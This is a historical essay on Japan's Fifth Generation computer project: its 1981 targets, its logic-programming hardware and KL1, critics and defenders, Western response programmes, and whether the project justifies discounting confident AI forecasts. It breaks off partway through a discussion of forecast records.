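# Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a caution against confident AI forecasts

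## What Japan planned and what was forecast, 1979–1984

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese state research programme that began in 1982 with an official term of ten years. Its goal was a computer that would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded it, and the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo ran it. The name placed the planned machines after four earlier generations, which engineers distinguished by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips with very large numbers of transistors. The project produced working computers but not the intelligence its planners had described, and writers on AI now cite it as a reason to distrust confident forecasts. How good a reason it is depends first on what was forecast,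 and the Japanese planners, their American admirers and the sceptics made rather different predictions.

Planning began in 1979. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body with government and industry backing, formed a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo. MITI officials organised the work, and the committee included professors and engineers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and other firms. Their findings appeared in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The motive was partly national pride. The committee wrote that Japan had become an "economic power" and should set its own goals instead of trying to catch up with other countries' computer designs. A lead in the field would also give bargaining power to a country with almost no oil and an ageing population. Japan announced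 the project in October 1981, according to *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982).

The rise of expert systems partly explains the project's timing. An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task, such as "if the patient has symptoms B and C, conclude disease A." Researchers had written such programs for medicine and chemistry, and the Digital Equipment Corporation used one, called R1, to configure customers' computer orders. *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 1982) noted that expert systems had begun to give commercially exploitable results. If a few hundred or a few thousand rules could earn money, it seemed sensible to build a machine that could search tens of thousands of them quickly.

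### Logic programming and its unit of speed

The Japanese chose logic programming as the basis of the whole design, a commitment whose extent surprised even Kowalski, who had helped to invent the method. An ordinary program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer derives answers from them by logical inference. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and colleagues developed in Marseille in 1972. A very small program might consist of two facts and one rule:

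- Aiko is a parent of Kenji.
- Kenji is a parent of Yumi.
- x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z.

Suppose someone asks whether Aiko is a grandparent of Yumi. No fact answers this directly, so the computer applies the rule, which replaces the question with two smaller problems. It must find some y whose parent is Aiko, then show that y is a parent of Yumi. The fact about Aiko gives y = Kenji, and "Kenji is a parent of Yumi" is also among the facts. The answer is yes, after three inferences, one using the rule and one using each of the two facts.

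Logical inferences per second, or LIPS, measures how fast a machine takes these steps. JIPDEC defined one LIPS as one syllogism per second, and estimated that each inference required between 100 and 1,000 ordinary instructions on a computer of the time. At 100,000 LIPS, a machine would answer the grandparent question in about 30 millionths of a second.

That doesn't require a new kind of computer. It becomes difficult when many rules and facts could apply at each step. With ten candidates per step, a chain of nine steps has a billion variants. A machine running at 100,000 LIPS would need nearly three hours to try them all, while one running at a billion LIPS would need about a second. That is a strong argument for speed, but the benefit is limited, because the second machine is 10,000 times faster and yet gets only four steps deeper in the same time.

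The planners wanted to gain the speed by running many processors at once, and logic programs seemed to suit this. Kowalski explained that when several rules lead to the same conclusion, different processors can try them simultaneously. Processors can also work simultaneously on the conditions of a single rule, but this is harder when the conditions share an unknown. The conditions of the grandparent rule share y, so one processor might find Kenji as y while another, starting from Yumi, finds her other parent.

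The Prolog system that Kowalski described also had a logical problem, because it treated any statement it could not derive as false. Given a small database about bicycles that did not mention pedals, it answered that a pedal was not part of a cycle. Kowalski called the assumption "extremely dangerous". Faster hardware does not fix this problem, because it does not supply the missing knowledge.

### The 1981 plan

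The committee divided the work into 26 research themes, from machine translation to chip design, and into three stages. Researchers would study six candidate machine designs, then narrow them to three in the middle stage and one or two in the last. Prototypes were due in 1990, and wide use was to follow during the 1990s. JIPDEC wrote that the intelligence of the finished systems would improve enough to "approach that of a human being".

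That phrase comes from the summary. The later chapters are much more specific, and set interim and final targets for most of the systems.

| System | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5,000 words, as an aid to translators | 100,000 words, several languages, 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
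| Dictation ("phonetic typewriter") | simple sentences, hundreds to thousands of words | about 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
| Spoken dialogue | several thousand words | about 10,000 words, "natural conversation" |
| Speaker identification | 50 to 60 people | several hundred people |
| Picture storage and retrieval | about 10,000 items | about 100,000 items |
| Knowledge base | 2,000 rules, 1 million data items | 20,000 rules, 100 million data items |
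| The board game Go | amateur "subgrade 10" | amateur "grade 1" |

The final target for inference speed was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). JIPDEC put existing machines at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so the plan required a thousandfold to hundred-thousandfold increase. The American computer magazine COMPUTE! (1983) likewise put big computers at no more than 100,000 LIPS, and an Apple II home computer at about 100.

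The speed target rested on a diagnosis of why AI had progressed slowly. The committee admitted that language programs still worked only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects, and that work on machine translation had declined after proving harder than people once thought. It gave three causes for the slow progress: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, entering data took a great deal of labour, and existing computers, built for arithmetic, ran inference slowly. JIPDEC judged the last of these the most harmful. If that was right, a fast inference machine would make the project's other goals achievable, but if the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to represent everyday knowledge, the engineers could meet every hardware target and still fall short of those goals.

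A related weakness of the table is that nearly all its targets are numbers of words, rules, speakers or pictures. Anyone could have checked the accuracy figure for translation and the playing grade for Go, but the table gives no test for "natural conversation" or for intelligence approaching that of a human being. The plan was therefore vague about understanding, though it set precise targets for quantities that engineers knew how to increase.

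Parts of the document, though, should be read as research goals rather than estimates of how likely success was. The committee wanted an ambitious target because it thought ambition would stimulate original research, and it provided for revising the final target along the way. It wrote that finding out early that an approach would fail was as important as success. Processing "comparable to human brain" was an ultimate goal, to be reached through intermediate steps. Kowalski, a friend of the project, summed up the 1990 target simply as a highly parallel logic programming machine for knowledge processing.

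JIPDEC's committee also made forecasts that can't be excused in this way. It expected robots of the 1990s to have senses and intelligence approaching those of humans. It wrote that computers would understand people's thoughts from everyday language, and it passed on "indications" that the new machines might help to make Japan fully self-sufficient in food.

### The American book

Most Western readers first learned of the project from *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum was a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems and co-founded two companies that sold AI software. McCorduck, a science writer, had written a history of AI.

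Feigenbaum and McCorduck went beyond the Japanese planners' forecasts of what the machines would do and how Japan would benefit, and wrote about which country would win. *The great race*, an August 1983 review in The Christian Science Monitor, summarized their argument that the country that introduced the new computers stood to become pre-eminent in the world, economically and strategically. They expected the effect on everyday work to rival that of the Industrial Revolution. They wrote that the United States had a lead of two to three years in the necessary technology, but "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day."

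They set out five options for America: do nothing, form industrial consortia, join forces with Japan, concentrate on software, or found a national laboratory for knowledge technology, which they strongly favoured. JIPDEC's committee had proposed joint studies with foreign researchers and had even recommended public relations work to prevent misconceptions about the project abroad. Nothing in the Japanese plan amounted to such a threat, but Western governments and companies nevertheless started their own programmes.

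### The doubts of 1983

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, assessed the project in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for the magazine *Reason*. He considered building parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that it would succeed. He was much more doubtful that the project could move the centre of computing to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years, because neither the level of intelligence nor the applications were clearly defined, and some of the goals needed "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance."

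McCarthy's example was common sense, his own subject. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on it, he was told "no-one". Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the institute, had about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and on loan from computer companies for three years. McCarthy admired how this was organised, but he thought people on three-year loans were unlikely to solve a basic scientific problem that had no known method.

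This is the most useful of the early forecasts, because McCarthy gave different odds to different parts of the plan and explained why. He thought the press became enthusiastic about AI roughly every seven years, but that this round had more facts behind it than earlier ones, since companies were now willing to pay for expert systems. He agreed that knowledge engineering, the craft of building such systems, would grow in importance. But he rejected the book's claim that it would dominate computing by the 1990s, along with the talk of a battle that only one country's computer industry could survive. He also warned against answering Japan with a single government plan modelled on the Apollo moon programme. Apollo could follow a plan because it did not depend on new scientific discoveries, whereas in AI nobody could tell in advance which research would matter.

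Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was far more hostile. In *The Computer in Your Future*, Weizenbaum (1983) expected the Japanese to build "some remarkable hardware", though nothing radically ahead of American designs. He argued that whether they could achieve the rest depended on how they defined their goals. AI researchers had announced in 1958 that machines could think, and by so loose a standard little remained to be done. If "judgment", "reason" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, he thought the prospects of anything like full success were "very dim".

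Weizenbaum spent most of the review on a different, moral objection. The book described a robot that would keep old people company and never tire of their stories, a mechanical doctor, and a newspaper that learned its reader's interests. He thought people in such a world would hardly need to meet, and he suspected that the real customer for the technology was the Pentagon. These worries do not depend on whether the forecast was correct, and if anything they grow as it becomes more likely to come true. The review is therefore weaker evidence about feasibility than its tone suggests.

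It also contains at least one doubtful reading. Weizenbaum quoted Moto-oka's promise that the new computers would eliminate "distortions in values" and compared it with the methods of totalitarian states. But "values" seems to mean prices here, because in JIPDEC's report the same words follow a paragraph about goods becoming too expensive in industries with stagnant productivity, and come just before the example of agriculture and fisheries.

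Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied to Weizenbaum in an exchange of letters in December 1983. Their letter was a joke throughout. They wrote that the robot companion had been "an obvious sendup", and that they were halting work on it to build Weizenbaum an expert system that could recognise one. They suggested replacing the computer with "reading and writing" in every passage he had quoted, to show that his complaints would fit any powerful technology. This is a fair reply to part of his moral argument, but the letter does not address whether the Japanese could do what they planned in ten years. Weizenbaum answered that even machines invented as a joke could and would be built, and that this made him gloomier.

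### The 1984 panel

By the following summer, people whose careers depended on AI were worried too. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a discussion that Drew McDermott of Yale chaired at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McDermott opened by describing a worst case five years ahead, in which the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme collapses, the fifth generation "turns out not to go anywhere", the Japanese government abandons computing, every start-up fails, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a period in which funding and interest decline after disappointed expectations. He did not think this outcome, or even a milder version, was very likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself to prevent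 it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him that he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He had not, and now thought that fifty might be too few. He feared that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that their executives would complain to the government when the results disappointed them. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticised the habit of concluding from a few working systems that "all it takes is more of the same", with 30,000 rules or a faster machine. He was talking about the field in general, but his criticism also applies well to JIPDEC's diagnosis.

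One panelist, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, disagreed that disappointment would do much harm. He argued that customers who got less than they had hoped for would still have something useful and would be better informed. An audience member then asked him to name successful expert systems other than R1. He listed several, including four or five more at Digital, but conceded that he did not know how much people used the ones outside the company or how much money they saved. This was weak evidence for a technology that was expected to dominate computing within about a decade.

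DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded work on speech understanding from 1970 to 1975, come to regard it as a failure, and then cut it back severely. Another questioner asked whether the same thing would happen again. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected many failures and a shakeout among the companies, but he said the chances of another such cutback were "nil" and thought government funding would hold steady or grow.

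## What was built in Japan and the West, and how it ended, 1982–1995

ICOT's first product was the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-user workstation that ran logic programs one step at a time. Researchers wrote software on it while they worked out how to build a parallel computer. Koichi Furukawa, who had worked on the project, wrote in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) that the designers had aimed to match the fastest Prolog system of the time, which ran on a large American computer. The PSI slightly exceeded that target, at about 35,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). ICOT made about 100 of them. The second model had a cabinet one-sixth the size and ran about ten times as fast, mainly because of a better compiler and an improved design.

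ICOT then joined PSI processors in a prototype, the Multi-PSI. In the last stage it built five models of parallel inference machine, a computer in which many processors run a logic program at once. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, one model had 512 processors and another had 256. The plan had called for a prototype with about a thousand, a number ICOT reached only by counting all five models together. The project also changed its programming language as it moved from one processor to hundreds, and people still argue about whether it should have.

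### KL1 and committed choice

Prolog handles alternatives by backtracking. It tries them in order, and when one leads nowhere it returns to the last choice and takes the next. Suppose that Aiko, the grandmother in the earlier example, has a second son, Taro, who has no children:

- Aiko is a parent of Taro.
- Aiko is a parent of Kenji.
- Kenji is a parent of Yumi.

If someone asks whether Aiko is a grandparent of Yumi, Prolog looks for a child of Aiko and finds Taro first. It then tries to show that Taro is a parent of Yumi, and fails. So it goes back, finds Kenji, shows that he is a parent of Yumi, and answers yes.

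This is easy on one processor. On several hundred, other processors may already be working with the value "Taro" when the first one detects the mistake, and all of them would have to undo their work. During a visit to ICOT, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro designed a language that avoided the problem by leaving out backtracking. Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler language on the same principle, and ICOT made it the core of KL1 (Kernel Language 1). ICOT wrote the software for the parallel machines in KL1.

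The principle is committed choice. Each rule can begin with a short test, the guard. The program picks one rule whose guard succeeds and never returns to the others. In the family example, nothing distinguishes the two facts about Aiko's children at the moment of choosing, so a KL1 program may pick either. If it picks Taro, the next step fails and so does the whole query, even though the right answer is in the database. The programmer can't put "is a parent of Yumi" in the guard, because guards can contain only simple built-in tests. The programmer can instead write the search by hand, with code that collects all of Aiko's children in a list and checks each one. That is little trouble with only two children to check, but much of the appeal of logic programming had been that the computer did the search itself.

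Furukawa nevertheless called the new language the project's most important achievement, because it let one group design hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history by Prolog specialists, judges that the change sacrificed elegance and function and arguably reduced the project's impact. Takashi Chikayama of ICOT conceded part of this in *Parallel Basic Software* (1994), writing that giving up automatic search had made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog and that ICOT had to extend a separate theorem-proving program to fill the gap.

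### Results against the 1981 targets

The project aimed for a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's description of its machines for a 1992 demonstration, credited the 512-processor model with about 250 million "reductions" per second. A reduction is one application of a rule, so roughly one inference. ICOT appears to have calculated this figure by multiplying the speed of one processor by 512, rather than measuring it. A single processor managed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second on a tiny program that joins two lists, and 512 of them would reach 250 million only if they never had to wait for one another. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, gave a lower figure in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), writing that the project had met a target of 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the planned range. Kahaner (1993), in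 *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reprinted a passage by Furukawa suggesting that a large machine might reach 1 billion, the top of the range, around the year 2000.

Even the lower figure is a thousand times the speed of the best machines of 1981, so the project passed this test, as McCarthy had expected.

ICOT also wrote a complete operating system in KL1, about 133,000 lines according to Bibel, and built a database system, Kappa, and a theorem prover, MGTP, on top of it. Its researchers wrote experimental programs for legal reasoning, genetic data and circuit design. The programme of *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) includes two systems for diagnosing faults and several for laying out or designing chips. Bibel reported that some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, which is hard to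 achieve. This was good computer science, and a sceptic in 1981 could reasonably have doubted that logic programming would support an operating system at all.

ICOT achieved much less on its language targets. It did not produce the planned translator, dictation machine or conversational computer, though it did build DUALS, an experimental program for understanding text. Philip Treleaven of University College London, a supporter of the project, acknowledged in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) the complaint that the estimates for speech had been too ambitious. Furukawa listed work on learning by induction, the inference of general rules from examples, among ICOT's theoretical topics, but the applications still depended on rules that people had written.

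Bibel declined to use the 1981 report as a checklist because he thought that would be "rather meaningless" for basic research. He thought the project had achieved its core targets and dropped "some less central topics" for good reasons. He said the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the final targets. But JIPDEC's committee had itself given figures for translation and dictation as final targets, so it is hard to call readers mistaken for treating them as such.

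### Why the machines did not become intelligent

Nobody wanted the hardware because general-purpose computers were cheap. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive machines as the main failure. Carl Hewitt of MIT gave two reasons for it in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009). Single processors were getting faster so quickly that machines with many processors struggled to compete, and the Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's designs into products. Hewitt had long promoted a rival to logic programming, so his criticisms of the method deserve some caution, but ICOT's own tests support him on the hardware. After the main project ended, Chikayama's group wrote a new version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers. When they ran it on a parallel inference machine, it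 was on average about as fast as the original, although it used none of the machine's special features. The result surprised them, though the comparison was imperfect because the old version carried extra overhead for parallel work.

If slow inference had been the main obstacle to AI, as JIPDEC's committee believed, fast machines from either ICOT or American chip makers should have removed it. Both made fast inference available, but neither a translator nor a conversational computer followed. I think this was the project's most informative result, or at least the one its planners would least have expected.

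Committed choice removed Prolog's search, which many AI programs depend on. This made ICOT's work less attractive to other Prolog programmers, but it probably did not decide the outcome. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* recounts that groups in Europe and the United States kept full Prolog and ran it on parallel machines, in some cases with real gains in speed. They did not get machines that understood human language either.

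How much AI research ICOT did is in dispute. Brian Gaines, a computer scientist in Canada, wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* in the mid-1980s that ICOT's activities involved "no direct research on artificial intelligence or human-computer interaction". He based this on a 1984 progress report, and it is too strong for the whole decade, because Furukawa listed much later work on formal reasoning and knowledge representation. But Furukawa added that ICOT had expected these subjects to become important applications for its parallel machines. By the end, AI was largely a source of test problems for machines that the 1981 plan had intended as a means to AI.

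The last explanation is the difficulty of supplying knowledge, since a faster inference machine can only draw conclusions from what people have put into it. The Japanese government committee whose 1985 proposals Gaines summarised observed that expert systems had captured specific but not general knowledge, and it listed common sense among the things researchers still had to formalise. This obstacle would have remained even if ICOT had kept Prolog and hired more AI researchers, which makes it the most convincing of the four explanations. ICOT never tested this explanation on a large scale, but the American project Cyc did.

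### The cost and the verdicts

Estimates of the project's cost differ mostly because they use different exchange rates and end dates. The yearly budgets that JIPDEC printed add up to about 54 billion yen for fiscal years 1982 to 1992, all of it from MITI. JIPDEC converted them at rates that fell from 215 yen to the dollar in the early years to 140 at the end, which gives about $327 million. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gave almost the same sum in yen but put it at $416.54 million, which implies a rate of 130 yen for the whole period. JIPDEC's method is fairer, because the dollar was worth more than 130 yen when MITI spent the money. Totals of nearly 57 billion yen run to 1994 and seem to include a two-year follow-on project, in which ICOT moved its software to ordinary computers.

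The New York Times reported on 5 June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close" and put its cost at $400 million. The story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. By then MITI was willing to give the software away, even to foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, said critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals".

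The foreign researchers who spoke at an ICOT evaluation workshop around the same time were much kinder. Bibel called the project an outstanding success, though he granted that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero". Their praise needs some discounting, because ICOT had asked for presentations from overseas researchers who had collaborated with it (Uchida and Fuchi, 1992, *Preface*), and Bibel admitted that others might consider him biased.

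Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, another collaborator, is more useful because he was willing to give unwelcome answers. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992) concluded that a whole computing system could be built on logic programming, but that people would not switch to it from conventional systems and that special hardware gave knowledge-based programs no advantage over general-purpose machines. He argued that many people had confused basic research with product development, and that a negative result in basic research is not a failure.

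The defence is partly right. The plan had allowed for approaches that failed, and the project also trained people. Ishikawa counted around 100 young engineers, while Bibel spoke of hundreds, including those who passed through ICOT from companies and universities. Some of the ideas also survived. *GLP* (Shapiro, 2026) describes the programming language Erlang as perhaps the closest descendant of ICOT's family of languages, which otherwise went out of fashion when the project ended. But the plan had also set dates for prototypes and for wide use, and the forecast that helped to fund the research was wrong even if the research was worth its cost.

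### The Western programmes

Bibel called the new Western research institutions and programmes "a direct consequence" of the Japanese project. That fairly describes what prompted them, but they had their own purposes and spent most of their money on things other than general AI.

The American Strategic Computing Initiative had the most ambitious AI goals. DARPA started it in 1983, partly to meet the Japanese challenge, according to The New York Times, and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. It planned three demonstrations: a vehicle that would drive itself across country, an assistant that would advise fighter pilots, and a system that would help naval commanders manage a battle. These were narrow military tasks, although DARPA hoped to accomplish them with general technologies for vision, speech and reasoning. Much of the money went to chips and parallel computers, which were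 not AI goals.

The vehicle was eventually able to follow a road at low speed, but the army was never able to use it, and DARPA ended work on it in the late 1980s. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI spending sharply, which Ohlander had almost ruled out three years earlier. The programme produced useful planning software and faster computers, and by the early 1990s its remaining money had shifted towards supercomputing.

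Britain set up the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1983 to 1988, out of alarm at the Japanese announcement of October 1981. It cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and companies the rest. Its main subjects were chip design, software engineering, "intelligent knowledge-based systems" and the interface between people and computers. Only the third was directly about AI, and its aim was mostly better expert systems rather than general intelligence. Alvey got universities and companies to work together and trained many researchers, but it did little to improve the British computer industry's market position, and the government did not fund a successor on the same scale. The European Community's ESPRIT programme also covered information technology in general rather than AI in particular. Its first phase began in 1984 with about 1.5 billion European currency units,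 half of it from industry.

American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits new laws on joint research with making it possible, though Congress passed the main American one in 1984, after MCC had started work. Member companies funded it with tens of millions of dollars a year. Much of the research concerned chip packaging, computer-aided design and software engineering, so MCC's overall record provides little evidence about AI. MCC produced some technology that its members used, but it was not the decisive answer to Japan that its founders had hoped for.

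One MCC project, however, did aim at general intelligence. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. His staff wrote down, in a formal language, facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that a person has to be awake to eat. Lenat expected that after about a decade of this work, Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest largely by reading.

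Cyc was therefore a serious, direct test of whether people could write down general knowledge by hand. By Lenat's count in 1995, it had taken about a hundred person-years and contained roughly a million hand-written statements about 100,000 concepts. That was fifty times as many statements as the rules JIPDEC had set as its final target for a knowledge base, although a Cyc statement and an expert-system rule are not quite equivalent. Cyc could answer some questions that ordinary expert systems could not, but it still could not learn well enough by reading to replace the work of its staff. At the start of 1995 Lenat moved the project from MCC to a new company, Cycorp, where people went on entering knowledge by hand.

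## How the project became an argument against AI forecasts

Most people who cite the Fifth Generation project today mention it in a sentence or two, in a list of times when people were confident about AI and turned out to be wrong. They have little interest in parallel logic programming. Some conclude that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, will arrive late. Others draw lessons about how to run research or talk to journalists.

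Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave the fullest version of this argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She described a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs bring bold predictions and heavy investment, then progress stalls and funding dries up. She placed the project in the upswing of the early 1980s, along with expert systems, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative and new work on neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from examples. She wrote that by the late 1980s these hopes "had all been dashed". That is slightly early for ICOT, which had yet to finish its largest machines. Mitchell also wrote that its AI work proved brittle, meaning it broke down in unfamiliar situations. This description fits expert systems better than ICOT, whose staff worked mostly on the machines themselves.

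Mitchell explains why the forecasts keep failing, which makes her version better than a bare list. She describes four mistaken assumptions, most of which fit the 1981 plan. One is that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the moon. JIPDEC's committee made much the same assumption when it extrapolated from expert systems with hundreds of rules to a target of 20,000. Another is that machines will find easy what humans find easy, but conversation proved much harder to program than chess.

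Mitchell also criticizes what Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. A programmer names a routine UNDERSTAND and comes to believe that it understands. McDermott advised naming it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. The project's unit of speed is a good example, because a billion "logical inferences" sounds like much more thought than a billion applications of a rule. The last idea Mitchell disputes is that intelligence needs no body, which matters less here because a machine that translates or takes dictation doesn't obviously need one.

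Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, uses the history to question forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said human-level AI is almost certainly harder than researchers think because over 70 years "it's always been much harder than we thought." But in Digital Watch's transcript *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he had "no doubt" that machines would one day match or surpass people in nearly every domain, possibly within a decade but probably later. LeCun has a commercial interest in this argument, because his company has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. He applies the same caution to his own approach, though.

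Other recent mentions are briefer. Silva, in *We Have Been Here Before*, mentions the project right after MYCIN and R1, two expert systems that did work, and states the lesson in a subtitle, "The Edge of Impressive Is Not the Edge of Everything". *Japan's Long Return to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens in Japanese laboratories of the 1980s, where "the future seemed already written". Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, looks at the wider history and finds seventy years of claims that a revolution was imminent. He suspects that business motives help keep talk of general AI alive.

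Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, draws on the AI winters to advise researchers to keep expectations realistic when they speak to the press. They lose little by doing so, and a sudden collapse of public interest would do the field great harm. This advice is sound even if the optimists have a fair chance of being right.

A researcher named Tomabechi, who took part in the project from Carnegie Mellon University and often visited ICOT, drew a lesson from it about how to order research rather than about forecasts. According to InterFM's *8月20日（木）放送のテーマ：「生成AIの日本の歴史」* (2026), he argued on Japanese radio in August 2026 that researchers should begin with mathematics and algorithms and only then design hardware to run them. He said the hardware became the goal because money in Japan goes more easily to things people can see. He remembered the budget as 10 to 15 billion yen a year, two or three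 times MITI's printed figures, but his diagnosis fits what ICOT built.

Tokyo College's *The Next Generation Computer* suggests that American histories treat the project as a "puzzling failure" although "AI" did not mean quite the same thing in Japan as in the United States. That difference is a fair reason not to judge ICOT by American goals, but it does not excuse the missed targets for translation and dictation, which were Japan's own.

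Those who use the project as a warning about forecasts rely on an argument that they seldom write out:

1. Confident forecasts about AI have usually failed.
2. Today's confident forecasts belong to the same class.
3. Therefore today's forecasts deserve a heavy discount.

This is an argument from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the past cases that someone compares a new one to. Those past cases are called the reference class. If nine in ten restaurants on a street have closed within a year, a new owner's confidence is not a good reason to expect the new restaurant to survive. The owner can reply that the record is wrong or that this restaurant is not like the others, and defenders of AI forecasts can make the same two replies.

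### Have confident forecasts usually failed?

Some early AI forecasts were clearly wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine-led scientific progress would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

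Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined these forecasts and many others for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to adjust for past over-optimism. He put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but after reading the famous predictions in context, he found that people commonly exaggerate some of them. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do", and Mitchell quotes the line as a typical overconfident prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact.

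In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed an even bolder forecast to Marvin Minsky of MIT, quoting him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He may never have made it. Minsky denied the quote, and the article contained clear errors, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot which could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

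Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is harder to classify. Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts him among the sceptics, because in 1963 Shannon wrote that the question of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Counting quotations can't settle how to classify him, but a base rate depends on such decisions.

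Surveys are better evidence than quotations, because they include people who would never have volunteered a prediction. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results:

| Time until adult human-level intelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
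| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| more than 50 years | 42% |

Nearly three-quarters of the survey's respondents did not expect computers to have the general intelligence of an adult by 1992, so the field as a whole was much less rash than its famous quotations suggest. But more than half expected it by 2022, and few people would say that computers had reached that level by then. Apparently nobody asked the respondents how sure they were, so it is impossible to say how many of these forecasts were confident.

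Muehlhauser's conclusion most relevant to the Japanese project was that the hype of the 1980s was mainly about commercially useful expert systems rather than human-level AI. A collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it, contained only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain, and had little to do with expert systems. Press coverage from the time gives Muehlhauser's conclusion some support. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs working.

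If Muehlhauser is right, the Fifth Generation project is a poor precedent for forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making such forecasts at the time. The 1981 report only partly fits his reading. Its numerical targets describe limited tools, but its promise of intelligence that would "approach that of a human being" goes beyond expert systems. Muehlhauser's list of sources includes Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book but not the Japanese report, and a collection of predictions by individuals could easily miss one made by a committee.

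The Fifth Generation project clearly missed its dated targets for translation and speech, but its forecast that computers would "approach" human intelligence was vague. Critics can fairly cite the project to show that AI projects promise too much. It is much weaker evidence against people who name a year for human-level AI.

Selection also biases the record. Most early papers on AI did not mention how soon human-level AI would come, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less motive to write about it than optimists did. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who is rarely quoted now, debated the subject with John McCarthy and Minsky in 1961. He told them he was "not at all converted", and asked of Minsky's predictions, "how long do we have to wait?" The collection of 65 forecasts is not a neutral sample either, because about 70% of it comes from three groups. Five forecasts came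 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

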